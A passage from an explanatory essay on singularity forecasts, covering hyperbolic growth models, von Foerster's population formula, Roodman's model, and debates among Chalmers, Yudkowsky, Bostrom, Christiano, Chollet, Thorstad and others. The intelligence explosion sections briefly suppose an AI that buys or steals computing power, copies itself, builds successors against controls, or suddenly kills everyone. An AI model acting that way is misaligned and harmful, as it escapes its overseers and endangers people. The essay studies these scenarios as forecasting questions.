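(x₀^(−e) − x^(−e)) / e = a·t

and therefore

x = (x₀^(−e) − e·a·t)^(−1/e)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(e·a·x₀^e). Since x is the bracket raised to a negative power, x goes to infinity at that moment.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. In the earlier example, with x₀ = 1, a = 0.01 per year and e = 1, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, so infinitely many fit into 100 years. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many would take forever.

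The date is very sensitive to e. It moves from year 100 to year 1,000 when e is 0.1, and to year 10,000 when e is 0.01. Small values of e are also hard to detect. When e is 0.1, the first doubling takes 67 years, compared with 69 under exponential growth, and someone with a century of imperfect data could easily miss the difference.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is about people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They found that the following formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7%:

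N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The population reaches infinity at t = 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles each time half of the time left before that date passes.

Von Foerster's group chose such a curve because, they suggested, people communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature and grow faster. Biologists usually assume instead that crowding slows population growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. The group gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years, and calculated that Napoleon could have used the formula to predict it to within 30 years.

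TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported at the time that von Foerster didn't really expect an infinite population. He wanted to draw attention to population growth and the need to control it. Other researchers kept checking the formula. Umpleby lists follow-ups in *Science* from 1975 and 1987, the second titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still larger than the formula predicted in 1994, halfway between the forecast and the predicted date.

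United Nations estimates show what happened next:

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2025 | 179 | 8.3 |

In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people.

World population fell below the curve around 1995, but its growth rate had dropped below the formula's by the late 1970s. The formula's yearly growth rate is about 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted date, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then declined. The population stayed above the curve for nearly two decades after its growth rate fell behind because of the lead it had already built up.

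*End of the world in 2026?* says that doomsday was "averted" around 2000 and blames the formula's failure on its lack of any limit on resources. A limit would have kept the predicted population from becoming infinite, but shortages don't explain the slowdown well. Food production kept up with population, and birth rates fell first in the richest countries. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. Demographers call this shift to smaller families, which usually comes as countries get richer, the demographic transition. Von Foerster's group had called for almost exactly this change, though they thought governments would need a deliberate control mechanism to achieve it.

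The stated margin of error was no help, because it covered only uncertainty about the numbers in the formula, not the possibility that growth would stop following the same rule.

### Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's model

World output might still follow such a curve even though population doesn't. In 2000 Hanson found that a few stages of exponential growth fitted estimates of output over two million years well. He called these stages growth modes and identified them with hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew roughly a hundred times faster in each mode than in the one before. In his later, rounded figures, it doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, 1,000 years under farming and 15 years under industry.

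A similar jump to a fourth growth mode would bring the very short doubling times of Hanson's later scenario of copied minds. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that this could happen within a century. The evidence is weak because the pattern contains only two transitions. It also doesn't show what would start the next mode, so any date from this method is very imprecise.

*Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) argues against separate stages of growth. It holds that both population and output followed hyperbolic curves, and that the Industrial Revolution caused no sudden change in them. The dispute is hard to settle because estimates of ancient output rely heavily on guesses about population and living standards. It matters for the forecast because, on Hanson's account, growth can stay steady for a long time and then jump, while growth along a single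 hyperbolic curve should already be visibly accelerating.

David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) adds random shocks to the hyperbolic curve. The shocks push output up or down, so the model produces a range of possible futures instead of one date. When the model starts from 2019 output, nearly all of these futures reach infinite output, and half do so by 2047.

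Roodman doesn't believe that output can become infinite. When he adds natural resources that the economy can use up to his model, output no longer becomes infinite, but explosive growth can then end in collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run and that the range of plausible futures is wide, which is a much more modest claim than a singularity in 2047.

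The main problem with the model is that recent growth has been slower than it predicts. Its median forecast for 2020 was about 7% growth, roughly twice the rate of an ordinary recent year. *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) puts the growth rate at about 3.2% in 1980 and 2.7% in 2014, so growth slowed over a period when it would have sped up on a hyperbolic curve.

The demographic transition may explain why growth stopped being hyperbolic. Suppose the rate of invention depends on both the number of people, L, and the level of technology, A, so that dA/dt = c·L·A, where c is a constant. In a poor farming society, better technology feeds more people, and L rises in proportion to A. The rate of invention is then proportional to A², which makes growth hyperbolic, with A becoming infinite at a finite date. Once people respond to wealth by having smaller families, L stops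 rising with A. If L stays constant, the equation gives exponential growth, which has no such date.

Davidson (2021) uses this kind of reasoning in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years in the richest countries. He then asks whether AI could restore the missing link between A and L. If machines can do people's work, including research, a richer economy can build more workers, and L rises with A again. He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year.

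So Roodman's date is best read as conditional on the old feedback still operating, and the evidence suggests that it broke down some decades ago. AI might restore it, but we cannot tell from the historical curve when engineers will build such AI. Cannell's date of about 2048 has the same weakness to the extent that it follows Roodman's model.

### Are the curves S-shaped?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis doubts that any of these trends will run away. He argues that what looks like exponential growth is usually the early part of an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and finally levels off. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

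dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

Here r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When x is 1% of K, it grows at 99% of the initial rate, and nobody could tell the curve from an exponential one. The growth rate falls to 90% of r when x reaches 10% of K, and to half of r at the midpoint.

Modis applied this idea to a list of turning points in the history of the universe, life and humanity, which others had used to argue that change is accelerating towards a singularity. He found that an S-curve also fitted them and that we are near its middle, where change is fastest. If he is right, the pace should now decline. But people have to choose which events count as turning points, and they know far more about recent ones. This problem affects Modis's curve as much as the curves he criticises.

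Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he expects their successors to keep the overall trend going. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve. The early part of the data can't be used to tell who is right, because it contains almost no information about the level at which growth would stop.

A slowdown shows up in growth rates before it shows up in totals, as it did for population. The trend in the price of computation mildly favours Modis, since Kurzweil's doubling time has gone from 12 months to 16. Increased spending can hide such a slowdown for a while. The largest training runs have grown much faster than chips have become cheaper, mainly because companies have bought more chips and used them for longer. That growth can't continue at the same rate indefinitely, because companies can't keep multiplying their budgets every year.

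## The intelligence explosion argument

Progress could speed up even without ever larger budgets if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. On this account, any system good enough at AI research would start an intelligence explosion, whether or not it resembles a brain, and "singularity" here means that process. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

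### Good's argument

Good made the original argument in a single paragraph in 1965. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

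The third step needs support, because a machine that designs better than people might still be unable to design anything better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that people designed the first such machine, so it lies within the limits of human design. A better designer can exceed those limits and can therefore design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine.

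Good expected the machine to contain artificial neural circuitry, but none of the four steps depends on it. Other passages in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* show that he thought computers were about a million times faster than the brain, the figure Cannell later relied on. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel", and that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but nobody has yet been able to test his claim about what the machine would do.

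Good's paragraph doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than its maker, or how long each would take to build. Later writers have mostly argued about those two quantities.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. He has three premises:

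1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so all three premises could be true even if takeoff were gradual.

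Chalmers appeals to the brain only to support the first premise. If the brain is a machine and engineers become able to emulate it, the emulation will be an AI. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it much faster. He considers machine learning and artificial evolution possible routes too, but doubts that programmers will write an AI by hand. Someone who thinks brain emulation is impossible can therefore still accept the first premise.

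The second premise depends on the "extendible method" described earlier. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily improve the process to produce a genius. Brain emulation is also hard to extend, but Chalmers expects it to help because fast copies could look for an extendible method. He thinks developers could readily extend a system produced by machine learning by improving its learning algorithm or training it further.

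### The proportionality thesis

The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its makers, and AI++ means 100 times human intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th reaches AI++. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

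Even with steady gains, the speed of an intelligence explosion depends heavily on how long each generation takes. Chalmers considers machines that need two years of their own thinking time to build a successor that thinks twice as fast. The first successor takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Physical limits would end the process sooner, but 49 generations might well fit into that time. If the machines never got faster, 49 generations would take 98 years.

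The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he concludes that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, if each generation takes a year and successive generations improve AI by factors of 2, 4 and 8, its ability outpaces any exponential curve but is still finite in every year. An explosion could therefore change the world very quickly without being a singularity in the mathematical sense.

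Chalmers restates his argument for people who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. Let G(x) be the level of some ability in a system x, such as skill at programming. Let G′(x) be the highest level of that ability in any system that x could create. He assumes that people can create a machine better than themselves, and that any later rise in G raises G′ by at least the same ratio. If the first machine is δ times as good as people, then

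G′(machine) ≥ δ · G′(people) ≥ δ · G(machine)

so it can build a successor at least δ times as good as itself, and the successor can do the same. The result is an explosion in programming skill. Whether science, warfare or anything else changes as much depends on how closely other abilities follow.

### How Chalmers thinks the argument could fail

Chalmers groups the obstacles by the part of the argument they would undermine. Structural obstacles would stop AI from improving itself. Human intelligence might be near the upper limit, people might be just short of being able to build anything cleverer, or the gains might shrink with each generation. He takes shrinking gains most seriously, but replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example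 shows that ability matters a great deal within the human range, but not that an extra 10% would matter as much far above human level.

He had called the proportionality thesis perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument, and he later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper in a journal had concentrated on it. Philosophers have since attacked the thesis directly.

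A second possibility is that the ability to improve AI grows explosively but is only weakly correlated with the abilities people care about. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. Even then, he thinks a very good AI designer could probably build separate systems with the missing abilities.

The third group, manifestation obstacles, consists of the defeaters. Some come from circumstances, such as a global war or a shortage of energy or money. Others come from motives. People might lose interest in building AI+ or forbid it, and an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was against its own interests. Chalmers considers motives the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

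However, Chalmers isn't confident that a ban would last. When he discussed this at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government wouldn't prevent such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. A single AI+ that badly wanted to create successors might also be enough to start the explosion, although if it wasn't the first AI+, the others might be able to restrain it. His conclusion is therefore much weaker than the claim that a singularity is inevitable once somebody builds the machine.

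He was also cautious about timing, writing in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He considered software the main bottleneck and had little faith in forecasts based on hardware trends.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the proportionality thesis into a question about investment, asking whether an AI that uses its intelligence to improve itself gets back enough extra intelligence to keep improving.

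He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the further decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

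In the case of AI, k stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Better software and rented computers would bring prompt returns, whereas gains that need a new chip factory would arrive late. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to introduce the idea and doesn't claim that AI must behave like uranium. He describes three possibilities:

- With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose the improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work, w. For w = 1,000 the first result is 6.908. Adding that to the work and trying again gives 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
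- With k slightly above 1, there is "intelligence combustion". AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and growth speeds up. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, whose economy of copied minds shows how drastic even the middle case could be.
- With k well above 1 on prompt returns alone, there is an explosion. An AI rewrites its software, buys or steals computing power, and becomes clever enough to design molecular factories that build faster processors.

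Yudkowsky argues that an intelligence explosion is likely. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers for thousands of years, but they have never been able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make such changes to itself, so he expects it to grow much faster than the human economy has. He also points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each advance in intelligence were far harder than the last. He admits that this comparison is "incredibly oversimplified". It is also indirect, since we can learn little from natural selection about how hard it is for a mind to redesign itself.

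None of this gives a date. Yudkowsky lists the timing of an intelligence explosion among the questions that people probably can't answer.

### Bostrom's formula, with numbers

Bostrom put the same issue into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

"Optimization power" is the effort that goes into improving the system, and "recalcitrance" is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, notes that the formula is true by definition. The forecast depends on the assumptions about the two quantities.

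Bostrom expects optimization power to rise sharply at what he calls the crossover, when the AI starts to do most of the work of improving itself. Before then, the feedback can be very weak. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of that time, so the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast.

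A small example shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the crossover is at an intelligence of 1 and superintelligence is at 100, and the AI starts by gaining 4 points a year. In both cases below, optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence. In the sudden case, recalcitrance stays constant, so the rate of improvement rises with intelligence and growth is exponential. In the gradual case, recalcitrance rises as fast as optimization power, so the AI keeps gaining 4 points a year.

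| Rise in intelligence | Sudden case | Gradual case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 months | 3 months |
| 2 to 10 | 5 months | 2 years |
| 10 to 100 | 7 months | 22.5 years |
| Total | 14 months | Nearly 25 years |

The first doubling takes almost the same time in both cases, so observers would find it hard to tell early on which process had started. If recalcitrance were instead inversely proportional to intelligence, growth would be hyperbolic and the formula would reach infinity in three months.

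Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could well be low around human level. A new AI might quickly read everything on the internet, its owners might buy far more hardware, or researchers might find the one missing idea when everything else was ready. He expects takeoff to last between minutes and years but doesn't rule out decades.

In the guide's discussion, someone raises the same objection that Byrnes faced, that developers will have used such easy improvements long before AI reaches human level. One participant answered that the right algorithm might be so different from earlier ones that it goes suddenly from not working at all to working. But the sudden takeoff then depends on a sudden advance in research, much as it does for Byrnes, rather than on AI improving itself.

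### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano accepts that AI will speed up its own development, but he expects the effects to build up over years. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so very powerful AI should arrive before incredibly powerful AI. If the incredibly powerful AI could make the economy grow by 100% a year, the weaker version might achieve 50%, and he thinks it will probably arrive years earlier.

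Under a test Christiano proposed, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be much faster than ordinary growth of around 3%. AI Impacts has compared the test with economic history.

Suppose growth starts at 3% and the rate doubles every year, to 6%, 12%, 24% and 48%. Output more than doubles over the last four of these years, before it has doubled in any single year, so this takeoff counts as slow. If growth instead goes from 3% to 30% and then to 300%, output doubles within one year before it has doubled over four, so the takeoff counts as fast.

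Yudkowsky answered in a 2021 debate that a nearly critical reactor existed an hour before Fermi's first critical one. He meant that a slightly worse version may come first, but only briefly and with much less effect. He expected the economy to grow at ordinary rates until AI suddenly killed everyone. He and Christiano disagree about whether systems just below the threshold are almost as useful as those just above it. Christiano's argument works better for products that improve by degrees than for a process that either sustains itself or dies out.

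The test also measures the economy, which may lag behind the technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily but accounts for too little of the economy to affect total output until shortly before it dominates. Output could then double in one year without a four-year doubling first. A fast takeoff by this test would therefore not prove that AI had improved suddenly.

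Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, instead measures takeoff by what AI can do, counting the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. If AGI arrives by 2100, he gives about a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than three years and 80% that it takes less than ten. He stresses that these figures aren't robust. They imply a 25% to 50% chance of a sudden takeoff by the two-year standard.

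### What each side should expect to see first

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion and someone who expects the cortical algorithm to bring superintelligence should look for different signs. The cortical view in the table is Byrnes's:

| What to watch | Explosion, sudden | Explosion, gradual | Cortical argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI does most of it in at least one company, and each advance brings the next one sooner | AI's share rises over several years in many companies | AI helps as other research tools do, and people may still make the decisive discovery |
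| Knowledge of the brain | No breakthrough necessary | No breakthrough necessary | Somebody works out how the cortex learns, perhaps in secret |
| Language models | Could start the explosion themselves | Could start it, after changing much of the economy | Keep improving at many tasks but stay worse than people at some important ones |
| World output | Perhaps no unusual growth | Doubles over four years before it doubles in one | No unusual growth from brain-like AI |

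The last row bears on whether ordinary economic growth is reassuring. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* says that in the gradual picture, the world already looks "pretty crazy" by the time AGI arrives. Ordinary growth just before AGI would count against that picture but fit both of the others. A 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's warning that in a fast takeoff "nobody need even notice anything unusual" until it was too late.

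Research inside AI companies is a better source of evidence. If AI systems did most of that research and progress still didn't speed up, that would be strong evidence for a fizzle, at least for AI of that kind. It would hardly count against Byrnes's view, since he already thinks language models lack what they would need to start a runaway process. If language models did start one and reached superintelligence, that would show that Byrnes was wrong about them and that superintelligence didn't require understanding the cortex.

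A small group could also surprise everyone with a system that learned like the cortex and soon surpassed people. Byrnes would then be right about the cause, but believers in an intelligence explosion could be right too, because a system that outdid people at AI research could still set off the process Good described. To find out, they would have to see whether the system designed better successors or gained most of its power from extra hardware and more copies.

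## The case that no singularity is coming

Some sceptics think an intelligence explosion can't happen. Others accept that machines may far surpass people but expect this to take decades, and some dispute only the predicted dates. In this section, "singularity" mainly means an intelligence explosion, because that is what most sceptics argue against.

### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

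François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. One of his reasons was that intelligence depends on a particular body, upbringing and environment, so improving the brain alone would achieve little. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

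In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered with the example of predicting coin flips. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row reveal nothing about the next flip, and no method of prediction can help. Laplace's rule of succession instead assumes that the coin has some fixed but unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives

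P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about 67%. Its estimate gradually approaches the bias of any coin, and it loses very little accuracy on a fair one. People are more general than the rule because they also notice when heads and tails alternate. So some methods are much more general than others in a world that has patterns, whereas the theorem gives equal weight to all the possible worlds that have none.

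The point about the environment is harder to dismiss, because any mind needs experience to learn. Yudkowsky replied that needing some experience isn't the same as needing a lot. He also noted that humans became far more capable than chimpanzees, even though both depend on their environment. The comparison shows that a better brain can make an enormous difference, but not that it does so quickly, since people needed many thousands of years to get from stone tools to rockets.

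### Thorstad's five reasons

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is willing to assume that general intelligence exists and that AI may approach the human level. But he doubts that a long period of accelerating growth will then make self-improving AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He called the growth assumptions behind this idea "implausible" in a working paper with the same title (Thorstad, 2022), but "undersupported" in the published version. He doesn't claim that such growth is physically impossible.

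He first argues that this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Even exponential growth may be too slow. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years at one doubling every two years. Fast growth also tends to level off, as population growth did after von Foerster's forecast. People who predict a thousandfold rise within months carry the burden of proof. But the world could change beyond recognition with much less growth than that, as it does in Hanson's economy of copied minds.

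Thorstad then compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, because the same amount of effort achieved one-eighteenth as much by the end. He argues that handing the work to AI wouldn't remove the problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for anyone to make.

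The chip figures are still compatible with an explosion. At one doubling every two years, those 43 years contain 21 or 22 doublings, so each needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. If AI systems did the research, and each doubling in their ability raised the effort they could supply by more than 14%, progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad himself notes that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research achieves, not about how much research AI could do. We also can't infer from Moore's law how quickly AI research gets harder.

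His third reason is that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows, a limit that also applied to Cannell's fast mind. Hawkins's slow experiments are one such bottleneck, and Thorstad adds mining, power generation and the building of factories. He concludes that one bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. But a slow step usually delays progress without stopping it. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster, but could do no new physics or biology experiments, might speed up AI progress 50-fold. Bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt a thousandfold speed-up but a much weaker reason to doubt a tenfold one, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

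Physical limits also make computer chips harder to improve. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat when engineers pack in too many transistors, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that every way of improving AI will eventually meet such limits. Yudkowsky agrees that limits exist, but says it is a fallacy to conclude that AI is harmless, since a supernova's heat is also limited and it is still dangerous. It matters how far above human ability the limits lie, and even those Cannell describes leave room for AI far more powerful than a person.

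Thorstad's last reason is that computer hardware has improved much more than computers' performance on tasks. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling.

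How much steady progress counts against a singularity depends partly on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every decade multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten each decade. Gains in weather forecasting are harder to convert in this way. In all these fields, steady progress came with exponentially growing computing power, so a self-improving AI would have to sustain that growth or find ways to make progress with less computing power.

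Thorstad also examines the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that one case from the early years of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns will stay high over many generations of machines. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers can avoid this second problem by talking about design ability instead of intelligence, but he would then need an example of a machine that is a good designer, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

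Bostrom's fastest scenario assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. He based this on the fact that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind chips rose 18-fold. However, Bostrom's formula measures the effort needed for each added unit of ability. The last doubling before 2014 added more than a million times as many transistors as the first, so by that measure chips still became far easier to improve. Thorstad's objection therefore depends mainly on his other point, that intelligence did not grow in step with transistors.

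### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet's second argument, which he repeated in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, is based on the history of science. He says science already improves itself, because it produces computers and the internet, which help scientists do more science. Yet he thinks it has progressed at a steady rate while the number of scientists and their computing power have grown exponentially. As a measure of progress, he prefers a study by Michael Nielsen to counts of papers and patents, which reflect only how many people are working. In the study, experts rated the significance of major discoveries over the past 100 to 150 years, and the total for each period stayed about the same.

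Chollet calls the cause "exponential friction". New researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, larger groups spend more time communicating, and the experiments that remain need more expensive equipment. He expects self-improving AI to face the same friction, though he says this is his intuition and "not like a mathematical proof". Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that a runaway process needs a loop that closes, amplifies itself and doesn't lose efficiency. It predicts momentous changes within a few years, but with progress "more linear than exponential".

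Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science but blamed human institutions for slowing it down, and he wouldn't expect them to slow down a single AI system. He also pointed out that each new person has to start learning from nothing, whereas an AI can copy what it knows. He cited the exponential growth of the world economy against the more general claim that self-improving systems progress linearly. That is a good counterexample, but steady growth of 3% a year is not an explosion.

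Chollet's own explanation makes science a less certain guide to AI. He suspects that society adjusts its research spending to keep progress steady, because people expect it to be. If so, science's linear progress partly reflects how much people choose to invest, and cheap AI researchers could change that. But they would still face the increasing difficulty he describes, so progress might only become faster while staying linear.

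Since then Chollet has written and spoken mostly about how to measure and build general intelligence. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Willison's weblog quotes his description of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles he designed, as the simplest possible test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. In an August 2024 talk, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that making large language models bigger won't produce AGI. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) describes his attempt to build it another way, so he doesn't think AGI is impossible.

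### Naam's square law and Gwern's reply

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam tried to estimate how much the difficulty of designing minds would slow AI self-improvement. He compared designing minds to simulating molecules, where even the fastest methods need work that grows with the square of the problem's size. If designing intelligence is that hard, he argued, an AI twice as capable as the whole team that built it could design a successor only about 70% as capable as itself. The pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes and criticises this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

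The 70% figure comes from a square root. An AI at level 2 can do twice as much work as its makers at level 1. If difficulty rises with the square of the level, twice the work reaches level √2, about 1.41, or 71% of 2. But this assumes makers at level 1 can build only a machine at level 1, and in Naam's example they have just built one at level 2.

Naam's follow-up post avoids the inconsistency by starting with a designer at level 1 who can build a machine at level 2. Each machine then builds the next according to

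next level = 2 × √(current level)

The levels run 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards 4. Every machine is better than its maker, but the gains shrink and the process never passes four times the ability of the original team. More generally, if difficulty rises with the level to the power p, and p is greater than 1, the ceiling is 2^(p/(p−1)):

| Power p | Highest level, relative to the original team |
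|---|---|
| 1 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 |

Naam took the square from chemistry by analogy, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. Gwern mainly objects that the model also fixes the amount of computation. An AI that has run out of easy improvements can buy more computers or copy itself. If ten copies worked together without loss, the ceiling for p = 2 would rise from 4 to 40. People don't work together that efficiently, as Chollet's point about communication suggests, but AI systems might lose less than people do.

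Naam also thought the difficulty might rise exponentially, as it does when more cities are added to the problem of finding the shortest route through them all. Gwern answers that results about this kind of difficulty usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, while useful work often needs only a good approximation. Programmers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

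Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, meaning how fast a particular program runs on particular hardware. Two systems can face equally steep increases in difficulty while one is a thousand times faster. But if difficulty is exponential, with each step up doubling the work, the faster system gets only about ten steps further in the same time.

Gwern replies that even a small lead can matter a lot. By their Elo ratings, the 2016 chess program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that means winning 94% of games, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern makes a good case that complexity theory doesn't rule out a singularity, though this doesn't show that one will happen. Naam remains doubtful. In September 2026, he wrote in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

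### AI as normal technology

Even very capable AI might change the world slowly if people and institutions take decades to adopt it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet, and they object to treating AI as a separate species that could become superintelligent.

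In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, the products that use it, early adoption, and the longer period in which people adapt. Language models are a method, for example, and an AI code editor is a product. A model's test scores are a poor guide to the later stages. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he said AI's large effects would take "decades, not months or years", because so many things have to go right before businesses get much out of it.

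His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objected that anything on the scale of electricity seems fairly abnormal. Mounk has a point if "singularity" means accelerating change, since a transformation of that size could make earlier trends useless for prediction even if it took 30 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against a sudden takeoff.

A stronger reply is that AI research depends much less on adoption by the rest of society. A company can use a new model in its own laboratory long before hospitals or courts decide whether to trust it, so slow adoption elsewhere needn't stop AI from improving AI. Byrnes would add that an AGI whose copies learned each job as people do would need less help from its employers. Laws and customers could still slow its adoption.

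Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and some readers accepted their view because the model disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned these readers that the argument didn't depend on models failing to improve. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model isn't enough to refute it. Rapid change across many industries would be much better evidence against it.

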